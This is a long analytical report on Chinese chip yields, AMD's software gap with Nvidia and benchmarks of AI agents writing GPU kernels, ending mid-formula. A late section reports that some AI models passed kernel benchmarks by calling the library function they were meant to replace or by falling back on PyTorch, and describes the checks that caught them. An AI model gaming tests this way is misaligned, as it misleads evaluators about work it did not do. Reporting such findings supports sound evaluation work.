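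Nobody has published a measured yield for N+3. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that its yields would be too low to make large AI chips viably. Epoch AI nevertheless places Huawei's Ascend 950 on N+3 and expects Huawei to produce about a million of them in 2026. Both can be right, because Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will pay prices that no other market would bear. Huawei has also made the chip easier to manufacture by using smaller dies. The previous model, the 910C, had two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, while the 950 has two of about 4 cm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 0.26 per cm², the smaller size alone would raise the yield of each die from 18 to 35 per cent.

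Low logic yields cost Huawei money, but they may not limit how many accelerators it can ship. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and denser chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 in its baseline forecast. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 4 cm². Even if only 20 per cent worked, 20,000 wafers a month would supply enough dies for about 3.4 million accelerators a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026 and considers memory the bottleneck.

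### Memory, packaging and losses that multiply

An HBM stack depends on the quality of its memory dies, the base die that routes their signals and the packaging that joins them, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. To make a stack, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each memory die, fills them with copper, grinds the die down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and bonds eight or twelve dies on top of one another. If every die were perfect and each layer had a 99 per cent chance of bonding properly, 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would work. If that chance fell to 95 per cent, only 54 per cent of the stacks would work.

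CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has a yield of 20 to 30 per cent on HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). SK hynix, the market leader, has a yield of about 70 per cent and began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that CXMT's samples performed more like the older HBM3 in tests, and that the company expected to begin limited production by the end of December. CXMT has also sent customers a second version intended to improve yields. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume on 25 November, although Huawei was shipping HBM of its own without naming the source.

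CXMT's trouble comes partly from limited access to machines. Lack of money is probably not the main cause, since the company raised $8.6 billion in a July share sale, according to The Investor. Epoch AI finds that, among the tools for stacking chips, American rules cover the equipment that fills the holes with copper and some of the equipment that etches them, but not the tools for aligning and bonding. Any shortfall in bonding is therefore more likely to come from lack of practice. A yield of 20 to 30 per cent before volume production is also not unusual, as Samsung's 3-nanometre process showed. How fast CXMT's yield rises in 2027 will be a better measure of its know-how than the current level.

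Packaging causes further losses. China has decades of experience in ordinary packaging, and Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength, though Taiwanese companies dominate advanced packaging. Testers discard bad dies and memory stacks before assembly, but when a package fails, the good parts in it are lost too. The share of each kind of part that ends up in a working package is therefore its own yield multiplied by the packaging yield.

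The HBM version of the Ascend 950 needs two logic dies and four HBM stacks. If 30 per cent of the dies, 25 per cent of the stacks and 80 per cent of the packages are good, the makers must start 2 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80), or 8.3, logic dies and 4 ÷ (0.25 × 0.80), or 20, stacks for each finished accelerator. (Epoch AI assumes the same packaging yield for an earlier Ascend.) Whichever part runs out first limits output. With a memory yield of 70 per cent and a packaging yield of 95 per cent, the makers would need to start only six stacks.

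Makers remove bad parts before packaging, so multiplying all three yields, which gives 6 per cent, understates how much of the output survives. The exception is when makers bond dies together before they can test them properly. Huawei plans to stack one logic die on another in this way for its Ascend chips around 2030. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of such pairs would work if the dies were the size of a phone chip, but only about 1 per cent if they measured 8 cm².

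### How Huawei grades its Ascend chips

Huawei recovers some of these losses by selling imperfect parts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the Ascend 950, with different numbers of working cores, cache sizes and memory stack heights. They attribute this variety to sorting, because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Some have defects, and others run too slowly or use too much power. Huawei sorts both the dies and the stacks into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors. Under the roofline rule, this pairing wastes little, because a slower processor needs less data per second to run at full speed. The earlier Ascend 910B also came in at least four grades.

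Not every variant comes from defective chips. Shan and Patel think that some exist only in simulation or for testing. Epoch AI also offers an explanation other than defects for the 950 with 96 gigabytes of HBM instead of 144. If one of its four stacks had failed, the chip would have 108 gigabytes and a quarter less memory bandwidth, but Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both versions. Epoch AI concludes that the 96-gigabyte version uses stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, which CXMT is more likely to be able to make in volume. In either case, the design allows for what Chinese factories can currently do.

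Because manufacturers sell chips in different grades, programmers who tune a kernel for one number of cores and one cache size may have to retune it for another. A shortage of manufacturing skill can therefore create extra software work for customers.

### Copy Exactly

A company that moves a chip process from one of its factories to another can see how much of its know-how transfers. In the 1980s, Intel's yields fell when it moved a process from its development plant to a production plant, and they took a long time to recover. Engineers at the new plant had made seemingly harmless improvements or bought a slightly different machine. Intel responded with a method called Copy Exactly, under which the new plant copies everything that might affect the process, from machine models and settings to pipe lengths and cleaning routines. Staff who want to change anything must justify it, and Intel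 then makes the change at all of its plants.

Engineers check the copy in stages. They compare each machine's inputs, such as gas flows and temperatures, then measurements on test wafers, then measurements on real products, and finally the yield. If they find a mismatch early, they can trace its cause before it ruins months of production.

Intel's Copy Exactly method transfers knowledge that nobody has managed to state, because engineers who cannot list which of ten thousand details matter can still reproduce all ten thousand. The makers of Fogbank, the American warhead material, would have had less trouble if they had kept buying the same impure raw material, even without knowing why it worked. However, Intel's plant in New Mexico is about 1,600 metres above sea level, so it cannot copy the air pressure of the development plant in Oregon. Copying settings also does not teach staff what to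 do when a machine drifts, and Intel still sent people between sites.

A rival cannot easily use the method, because it requires access to the original factory and identical machines from suppliers. SMIC has neither, so it had to work out its own recipe on older lithography machines, even though it knew that TSMC had succeeded.

### Four transfers

In 1976 ITRI, a government research institute in Taiwan, licensed a chipmaking process from the American electronics company RCA. About 40 Taiwanese engineers trained at RCA's plants, and in 1977 ITRI opened a pilot factory in Hsinchu. Within about six months its yields were around 70 per cent, compared with around 50 per cent at RCA. Engineers from the programme went on to found or staff much of Taiwan's chip industry, including TSMC.

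RCA supplied both the documents and the training, and the state paid for the machines, so the case does not show which of these mattered most. It does show that capable newcomers could learn chipmaking in about a year and a half when the technology's owner wanted to teach them. The case is weaker evidence about accelerators, because RCA's process was already behind the leading edge and had features of about 7 micrometres, roughly a thousand times the "7 nanometres" of SMIC's node. It therefore had far fewer steps and much wider tolerances.

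**TSMC in Arizona.** TSMC announced the factory in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. That October John Naughton, a columnist for *The Guardian*, attributed the difficulties to tacit knowledge and compared them to the trouble the physicists Collins studied had with their lasers. *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News*, a post by the consultancy DevelopSense, quotes the column with approval.

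The factory's later record fits this explanation poorly. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips there in the last quarter of 2024, and that October an executive said that trial yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The delay came before the factory had any yields to measure. DeGiorgio told TechSoda that costly delays at Asian chipmakers' new North American sites rarely come from pure engineering. More often, local authorities have to review equipment that the makers certified in Asia, or foreign contractors do not know the building codes. He did not name TSMC, and his expertise is in risk, not process recipes.

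Tacit knowledge still played a part, and people had to bring it with them. TSMC had trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan for a year or more and sent many experienced staff to Arizona. This case doesn't show how long a factory would have taken without TSMC's help.

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), founded in 2017, promised 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips and announced a total investment of 128 billion yuan, nearly $20 billion. It hired a former head of research at TSMC as chief executive, recruited dozens of TSMC engineers and received an advanced DUV machine from ASML in December 2019. Weeks later it pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. The founders had no background in chips, and private investors had not provided the capital they promised. The district government warned of a large funding gap in July 2020, and the city took over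 the company that November. HSMC had not produced a chip when its staff lost their jobs in early 2021.

HSMC thus had a group of people who had done the work before, the kind of people a newcomer lacks under the tacit-knowledge explanation. They never had a finished factory to work in, and HSMC failed because of money and management.

**GlobalFoundries in Chengdu.** In 2017 GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, agreed with the city of Chengdu to build a factory there, in a partnership they valued at $10 billion. The factory would start with an old process transferred from Singapore, then add a 22-nanometre process that the company already ran in Dresden. In 2018, under a new chief executive who was cutting costs, GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometre project and dropped the first phase at Chengdu. Too few customers wanted 22-nanometre chips to fill a second factory. The partners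 closed the site in 2020 before it had made anything for sale. GlobalFoundries had the know-how and could buy the machines, so the project failed because demand was lacking and the company changed its strategy.

| Transfer | Result | Main explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA to ITRI, 1976 | Success | Willing teacher, trained staff and state money | Moderate: they all came together |
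| TSMC to Arizona, 2020 | Late start, good yields | Delay from construction, permits and labour; know-how moved with staff | Fairly high for the yields, moderate for the delay |
| HSMC, 2017 | No chips | Missing money and bad management | High |
| GlobalFoundries to Chengdu, 2017 | No chips for sale | Weak demand and a management decision | High |

The two failures provide little evidence about whether know-how can be transferred, because neither project got far enough to test it. The two successes had the full cooperation of the company that owned the process. A rival under export controls does not have that cooperation, so these cases don't show whether it could succeed.

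A transfer inside China may be a better test. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest contract chipmaker, has started 7-nanometre production and aims to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to sources cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The outlet considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. Both companies face the same export rules, so if Hua Hong quickly matched SMIC's yield, the know-how would have moved despite any shortage of machines. Neither company has published its yield so far.

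## What published software and open standards pass on

Chip factories keep their process recipes secret, but anyone can download the software used to write AI models and read the standards for instruction sets, chip-to-chip links and server racks. AMD, the American company that competes most directly with Nvidia in GPUs, has this access too. TSMC also makes AMD's chips on the newest processes, memory makers sell it HBM, and no export control limits what it can buy. Even so, its accelerators delivered less AI performance than Nvidia's for years.

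### The open layers

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that Meta created and an independent foundation now runs. Its code defines a long list of operations and what each one must compute. Each chipmaker has to supply the kernels that carry out those operations on its hardware, and PyTorch sets no minimum speed for them. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs run the public releases, and Google's TPUs run PyTorch programs through a separate compiler.

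Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, can do part of the kernel writer's job. MLIR, a toolkit that Google started and gave to the open-source LLVM project, supplies common parts for building compilers, including ways to represent a program at each stage of translation. Nvidia and AMD both use MLIR in parts of their software. A chipmaker that uses it still has to describe its own hardware and work out rules for cutting matrices into tiles and timing the movement of data.

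OpenXLA, another project that began at Google, offers a standard list of operations and a compiler that optimises a whole model at once. The most competitive hardware behind it is Google's TPU, but Google releases the part of the compiler that targets TPUs only as a compiled program, without its source code. A rival can therefore study how OpenXLA compiles models for GPUs but not how Google optimises them for TPUs.

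Triton, from OpenAI, lets programmers describe work on tiles of a matrix in Python, and its compiler divides the work among the chip's threads. Programmers therefore need much less of the skill that tiling used to take. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *AMD 2.0*, reported that Triton kernels fell well short of the best attainable speed on Nvidia's GPUs and further short on AMD's. Triton's lead maintainer had told programmers that "AGI won't come from 10% faster matrix multiplications", but gains of that size matter a great deal to chipmakers. Nvidia also offers languages that give programmers finer control.

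RISC-V, a free instruction set from the University of California, Berkeley, specifies the instructions a processor must support and the exact effect of each. Designers still decide how many instructions to run at once, how to arrange the caches and how to lay out the circuits. Nvidia puts small RISC-V cores in its GPUs to manage them, and Meta and the start-up Tenstorrent use such cores to control matrix units of their own design. RISC-V saves these companies licence fees, but most of an accelerator's speed comes from the matrix units.

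UCIe, a standard that Intel, AMD, TSMC and others launched in 2022, sets the contact spacing, signalling speeds and data format for the link between two dies in one package. The designer still has to create the circuits that drive the link, and a packaging company has to place the dies accurately enough to connect them. Leading accelerators have mostly used private links instead. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, stacks eight processor dies on two base dies and surrounds them with twelve HBM stacks. AMD depends on TSMC's bonding and packaging for this, and a company without them could not build the chip from the UCIe documents.

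UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, the connection inside Nvidia's racks. Its first specification, published in April 2025, defines how an accelerator reads and writes the memory of others through a switch, but no suitable switch was ready for Helios, AMD's first 72-GPU rack. AMD therefore sends UALink messages through Broadcom's Ethernet switches, which could reduce performance, according to *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026). Each switch has 512 lanes, which do not divide evenly among 72 GPUs, so Helios uses 432 and leaves 16 per cent idle. Nvidia uses all the lanes of its own switch, which it designed for a 72-GPU rack.

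Ultra Ethernet covers traffic between racks. It lets a network card send one message over many paths and accept the pieces out of order, which avoids congestion when thousands of GPUs send at once. Makers still have to design the cards and tune how they react to congestion. AMD builds cards to this standard, and Shan and colleagues think they address the same problems as Nvidia's private system. But in July 2026, AMD's card had none of the nightly tests that Nvidia's had in llm-d, an open-source program for running models across many servers.

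The Open Compute Project, which Facebook founded in 2011, publishes designs for racks, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia contributed its Blackwell rack design in 2024, and AMD's Helios uses a rack format from Meta. The drawings give dimensions and connectors but not a method for assembling the rack quickly. AMD also borrowed the internal cables that had slowed assembly of Nvidia's Blackwell design, and it was too late for AMD to change course when Nvidia announced trays without them. AMD's signalling circuits are weak, so up to 85 per cent of the links inside the rack need retimers, chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Each rack has more than 550 retimers, which technicians have to tune.

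### Conforming to a standard and performing well

A kernel can meet its specification exactly and still be slow. PyTorch programmers can multiply matrices with either torch.matmul or F.linear. For a couple of months in 2024, both gave correct answers on AMD's MI300X accelerator, but F.linear, the command most PyTorch users call, was much slower. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) explained in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* that AMD had two libraries of matrix kernels, and only torch.matmul used the one AMD had optimised for the MI300X.

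AMD's libraries also had to choose among several algorithms for each matrix shape, and for most shapes they chose badly. AMD offered a setting that tried the alternatives on the user's own machine, but this took one or two hours, and users had to repeat it after even a small change to their code. Nvidia's library chose well for most shapes without this search, because Nvidia had run the trials in advance and shipped the results. The right choices differ from chip to chip, so no PyTorch document could contain them, but they are not tacit, since a computer can find them by trial.

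Sometimes an open standard is weaker than a company's own design. The Open Compute Project publishes a 4-bit number format, MXFP4, which AMD adopted, while Nvidia has its own, NVFP4. Both can store only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so both multiply each block of numbers by a scale factor. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as factors and uses one factor for 32 numbers, while NVFP4 allows finer steps and uses one for 16. If a block contains 9 and 0.8, MXFP4 with a factor of 2 stores them as 8 and 1, while NVFP4 with a factor of 1.5 stores them as 9 and 0.75. The extra factors raise storage from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per number. Shan and colleagues report that developers are quickly making NVFP4 their default for 4-bit models, and AMD supports it in the MI455X.

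### What people mean by the "CUDA moat"

Analysts call Nvidia's software advantage the "CUDA moat". The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* divides it in two. The first is CUDA itself, with its ready-made kernels, debugging tools and the code that lets thousands of GPUs train one model. The second is the millions of lines of code that customers have written on top of it, which make switching slow and costly. Amazon once described CUDA in internal documents as a major obstacle to the use of its own AI chips.

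Patel and colleagues emphasise a third part, the four million developers outside Nvidia who use CUDA. These developers pass "tribal knowledge" to newcomers, report bugs quickly and usually write new kernels for Nvidia first. The researcher who published FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention layers, supplied CUDA code, and AMD took several quarters to produce its own optimised version.

Secrecy explains little of this, because AMD could read and copy much of the code. It has a tool that translates CUDA programs for its own GPUs, and its communication library, RCCL, is a modified copy of Nvidia's NCCL. Copying left AMD with a problem like the one Soviet computer makers had with IBM. When Nvidia rewrote NCCL in 2025, Patel and colleagues expected AMD to spend thousands of engineering hours merging the changes into its copy while Nvidia's engineers worked on new features. By then AMD was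 planning to write its own library. AI agents that port code may weaken the first part of the moat, but customers would still have to check and tune the result.

### AMD's record since 2024

The MI300X, which AMD launched in late 2023, had better published specifications than Nvidia's H100. Patel and colleagues spent five months testing both for SemiAnalysis.

| December 2024 | AMD MI300X | Nvidia H100 |
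|---|---|---|
| Advertised memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Advertised 16-bit speed | 1,307 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Measured 16-bit speed, matrix multiplication | about 620 TFLOP/s | about 720 TFLOP/s |
| Measured share of advertised speed | 47% | 73% |
| Measured 8-bit speed, matrix multiplication | about 990 TFLOP/s | about 1,280 TFLOP/s |

Even these AMD speeds depended on a special version of the software that an AMD engineer had put together by hand, which took about five hours to build. With the versions that ordinary users could download, the H100 trained every test model faster, in some cases by more than 2.5 times. Shortly before publication, AMD asked for a delay and sent an unfinished development version, with which the MI300X beat the H100 on two Llama models. The chip could therefore do much more than customers were getting from it.

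The network tests showed a similar gap, with 32 MI300Xs combining their results over Ethernet at half the speed of H100s on Nvidia's InfiniBand network. Nvidia's own Ethernet product came close to InfiniBand's speed, so the Ethernet standard was not the obstacle. Nvidia had tuned its library, network cards and switches to work together, while AMD was using network cards from another company.

SemiAnalysis gave AMD no chance of closing the gap at that point. Hours after the article appeared, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, asked to meet its writers. By April 2025 AMD had added MI300Xs to the automated tests that check changes to PyTorch, which had previously included none, and SemiAnalysis thought AMD had a real chance of catching up. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, May 2025) found mixed results in inference, the work of answering users. The MI325X, AMD's next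 chip, beat Nvidia's H200 on the largest Llama model when both used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. With Nvidia's own program, however, the H200 reached up to 1.5 times the MI325X's throughput.

By then the leading AI companies were running models in a more complicated way. They used disaggregated inference, in which one group of GPUs processes prompts and another generates answers, and wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many servers. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) described a "composability problem" at AMD, whose engineers had each technique working alone but could not reliably combine them. Until March 2026, one combination made DeepSeek-R1 score close to zero on a set of school maths problems, although it scored over 95 per cent without the extra technique.

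In July 2026 Shan and colleagues gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it sped up production of Helios and gave its programmers enough GPUs to test their code on. AMD's performance on a single server had improved quickly, but making many servers work together was harder. Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, called Helios the first AMD generation to match Nvidia's flagship rack on specifications at launch.

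A month later, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with much longer prompts than earlier tests used. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia did more than 20 times better at one demanding speed. AMD's own program, ATOM, did much better than the open-source ones and beat Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack on part of the range for Kimi K3, the largest model tested, but few AI companies use ATOM in production because it lacks features they need.

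AMD's own numbers are better. AMD (2026) reported that the MI355X ran inference 3.3 times as fast and training 2.4 times as fast with new software as with its ROCm 7 release, averaged over three models each. AMD ran these tests itself on eight-GPU servers. For one of the three inference models, it also switched from an open-source program to ATOM, so customers who don't use ATOM will miss some of the gain. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) argues that the MI355X often matches or beats the Blackwell rack when both run in the same mode. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's results, because much of Nvidia's lead came from modes that AMD's software handled badly.

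In November 2026 the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark. AMD says this is up to 30 per cent higher than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). This is stronger evidence than the comparison AMD (2026) made in July, which relied on modelling. But the test was "offline", meaning it ignored how long each user waits, and Chen and colleagues warn that such tests give overly optimistic results.

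### What AMD's gap measures

Under-investment is the best-supported explanation for AMD's software problems. In 2024 AMD's RCCL team had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while Nvidia's NCCL team could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. In the first quarter of 2025 AMD spent $749 million buying back its own shares and about $13 million on computing clusters for its developers. It also paid its AI programmers less than Nvidia did. Missing expertise does not explain some of the bugs. AMD had fixed an attention bug in its internal software by 30 May 2024, but the fix did not reach any public version until October. Progress sped up after AMD spent more on testing, as the under-investment explanation predicts. But AMD also changed its priorities and got free advice from SemiAnalysis at the same time, so spending alone cannot explain the improvement.

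Late entry made each shortfall worse. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, nine years before AMD released ROCm. AMD's MI325X was meant to compete with the H200 but reached customers in volume only in the second quarter of 2025, when most preferred Nvidia's newer B200. AMD's MI355X systems linked only eight GPUs at full speed, against 72 in Nvidia's rack, and SemiAnalysis expected AMD's GPUs to exchange results at least 18 times more slowly than Nvidia's.

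Customers' habits mattered too, because software improves where people use it. Meta, PyTorch's lead maintainer, did not train its models on the MI300X, and the parts of PyTorch that Meta did not use on AMD hardware had many bugs. Older Nvidia chips can have the same problem. The H100 generation performs poorly on Kimi K3, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this mainly to the lack of kernels tuned for that model. A slow result can therefore mean only that nobody has tuned the software yet. To change customers' habits, AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta stock options that Shan and colleagues value at close to 105 per cent of the price of the hardware, if AMD's share price reaches $600 and the customers buy enough.

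The best evidence for a gap in tacit knowledge is the chip itself. AMD's MI455X uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process for its processor dies, one generation ahead of Nvidia's Rubin, and contains more silicon than any competing package. Yet its peak 8-bit speed is only 14 per cent higher than Rubin's, at 20 PFLOP/s against 17.5. Shan and colleagues blame AMD's weaker GPU architecture. Given AMD's advantages in process and silicon, a lack of machines or factory output cannot explain why the lead is so small. The weak signalling circuits in AMD's Helios also suggest a gap in tacit knowledge. Some of the missing architectural skill must be open to study, however, because several features of the new chip closely resemble Nvidia's, and one unit that moves data between memories is almost identical.

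Software expertise is also concentrated in a few people. Five or six engineers do most of the work on MoRI, AMD's library for moving data between servers, and Shan and colleagues say most of AMD's best software engineers work in Shanghai. AMD has been able to hire such people, so money and time can close this part of the gap.

### How long the gap lasted

| Technique | On Nvidia GPUs | On AMD GPUs | Lag |
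|---|---|---|---|
| FlexAttention, which generates custom attention kernels | August 2024 | around the start of 2025 | about 6 months |
| Disaggregated inference with wide expert parallelism | early 2024 | January 2026 | about 2 years |
| Disaggregated inference for the MiniMax M3 model | at the model's release in 2026 | at the model's release | none |

The MI300X took about a year to approach the speeds its hardware allowed, and AMD took roughly 18 months after changing its priorities in January 2025 to become competitive on common single-server tests. The MiniMax result shows that AMD can now support a new model immediately, but in August Nvidia still led by a wide margin on that model with long prompts. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding engineers who tuned for short prompts. SemiAnalysis's earlier benchmark used short prompts, and AMD's automatic tuning software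 took its targets from that benchmark. AMD's gains on the benchmark therefore probably overstate its progress elsewhere.

New hardware reopens part of the gap. The MI455X groups its threads differently from earlier AMD accelerators, so AMD has to rewrite and retest many kernels, while Nvidia kept a very similar instruction set from Blackwell to Rubin. In July 2026, four months before the MLPerf result, AMD's software could not yet run wide expert parallelism on Helios.

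AMD's programmers still have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia gives its own. A company that cannot make enough accelerators for its customers would find such a shortage harder to fix, because every chip it gives its programmers is one it cannot sell.

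## Whether AI agents can supply the missing software expertise

AMD has been short of programmers who can make its chips run fast. A company that cannot hire such people may now be able to use AI agents instead. An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again without waiting for a person. Writing kernels suits agents better than most expert work because of how kernel engineers do it.

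An engineer starts by running the kernel under a profiler, a tool that records when each part of the chip is working and when it is waiting. It may show that the arithmetic units spend half their time waiting for memory. The engineer guesses at a cause, rewrites part of the kernel, checks that the output still matches that of a slow but trusted version, and times the result. Much of the tacit skill lies in guessing the cause. An experienced engineer may need a few attempts where a beginner needs dozens, but an agent that can make hundreds of attempts can get by with worse guesses.

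*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a good guess. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, applies five update steps to a large rectangular matrix. The obvious program multiplies by the large matrix twice in every step, or ten times in all. An expert program does most of the computation on a smaller square matrix and needs only four multiplications involving the large one.

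A computer can test such an idea within seconds, without anyone's help, by comparing the kernel's output with the trusted version's and timing the kernel. As with Collins's lasers, there is little room for dispute about whether a kernel works. Wang, Attard and G. (2026) describe a similar experience with web software in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*. They report that Anthropic's model Claude built the benchmarks and then worked to improve the scores, a method they sum up as "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster." The time until a user could type on a freshly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55.

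### Expert designs as written instructions

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, took 26 tasks from widely used AI software and gave five models up to 350 turns per task on Nvidia's B200. Each model attempted every task twice. In one run it received a task description, a slow PyTorch version and the testing tools. In the other it also received notes on an expert's design, which covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level tricks but left out the expert's code and tuning settings.

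| Model | Correct without notes | Correct with notes | Speed without notes | Speed with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 50% | 59% |

Speeds are relative to the experts' kernels, which ran about 42 times as fast as the plain PyTorch versions. The averages for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 include a fixed penalty for each failed task.

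Claude Opus 4.8 went from 59 to 99 per cent of expert speed when it received the notes. If we classify a gap by what closes it, most of what this model lacked was explicit knowledge, because a document supplied it. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without any notes, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had reached little more than half their speed. The notes also cost little to use. Running all 26 tasks with Opus 4.8 cost $632 without them and $820 with them, or roughly $24 and $32 per kernel.

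The comparison probably favors the agents somewhat. Each expert kernel had to work for every matrix size in its task, while the Muon task let an agent write a separate kernel for each size. The experts' code also comes from public projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention, so the models may have seen it in training. A programmer working with a new chip and a new kind of model has no such examples.

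The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 gained the least from the notes. A Chinese chipmaker that had to rely on them would get kernels that run at a little over half of expert speed, which for many purposes is still better than no tuned kernel. But it might be able to use the American models, as the Alibaba researchers evidently could.

### Correct kernels and fast kernels

Agents produce correct kernels much more reliably than fast ones. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 210 operations on Nvidia's A100, an older GPU. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote correct kernels for 87 per cent of them with Opus 4.6, a model several versions behind the current one. The same model got only 41 per cent right when it had one attempt and could not run the code. But the agent's correct kernels ran on average at 0.78 times the speed of the existing ones. For 50 routines from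 cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library of matrix kernels, the agent was right 94 per cent of the time and reached about half of Nvidia's speed.

AMD's engineers ran a similar test on their own hardware, the MI300X. They gave six combinations of agent and model 44 of the 214 tasks in *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Nearly every kernel the agents produced was correct, but so was the starting code, and the score depended mainly on how much faster an agent could make it.

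| Starting code | Tasks | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | GEAKv3, AMD's specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels in HIP, AMD's version of CUDA | 20 | 6.08× (median 3.05×) | 9.04× (median 3.03×) |
| Triton kernels | 20 | 1.95× (median 1.04×) | 2.75× (median 1.31×) |
| rocPRIM, a library AMD had already tuned | 4 | 1.15× (median 1.11×) | 1.20× (median 1.17×) |

A few very large gains pull up the averages in the first two rows, so the medians better describe a typical kernel. In the last row the agents found little to improve because engineers had already tuned the code. Agents therefore seem most useful on code that nobody has had time to tune. Much of AMD's software gap was in such code, and a newcomer's whole library would be untuned.

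Results on less common hardware varied more. Zang and colleagues tested the same agents on 110 of their tasks across six kinds of chip, including those of the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was 83 to 96 per cent correct on all six. But on one chip, which the researchers do not name, its kernels ran at 0.18 times the speed of the existing ones, compared with 0.86 times on Nvidia's. When it used the Chinese model GLM-5.0, AutoKernel, an agent built specially for kernels, got 87 per cent right on Nvidia's chip and 25 per cent on Iluvatar CoreX's.

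Some of these failures had little to do with the agents. Iluvatar CoreX's compiler hung or crashed on some programs, and Moore Threads' software rejected calculations that mixed two sizes of integer. Agents can work around such faults, but an immature software stack slows them down much as it slows human programmers. On the five non-Nvidia chips, agents used between 1.27 and 2.06 times as many tokens as on Nvidia's and took up to twice as long.

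*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder standard in a separate benchmark. Alibaba's engineers chose its 30 operations by recording what more than 10,000 accelerators spent their time on while serving users. Five operations accounted for about 64 per cent of the weighted time, so they largely determined the score. The best of six agents reached 10.7 per cent of the speed that the roofline rule allows, and none matched the kernels Alibaba was already using.

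Human programmers also fall far short of that ceiling. When Yang and colleagues gave an agent a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation, one of the stronger models rose from 28 to 42 per cent of the ceiling on a small set of operations. Its attention kernels then beat the hand-tuned ones in production. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents had lacked domain knowledge more than coding ability, which fits Opus 4.8's improvement with an expert's notes.

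### How agents passed without writing a kernel

Automatic feedback is useful only if the test measures the right thing. In KernelGenBench, some models called the library function that they were supposed to replace. Zang and colleagues caught this by running each program a second time with its kernel swapped for an empty one. If the answers were the same, the kernel had not contributed to them. Their checks stopped 43 such submissions. Yang and colleagues found that 84.8 per cent of the answers from Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Max were correct, but only 43.8 per cent of its code used the kernel language they had asked for. Much of the rest relied on PyTorch instead.

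Huawei's programmers designed their own benchmark with this problem in mind. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, describe 53 operations and 1,060 test cases for the Ascend 910B2. Another 80 cases for each operation stay hidden on Huawei's servers, so an agent cannot tune its code to them. The harness gives no credit for speed unless it can see that the submitted kernel ran on the chip. A correct kernel earns a speed score of

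(B − L) ÷ ((K − L) + (B − L))

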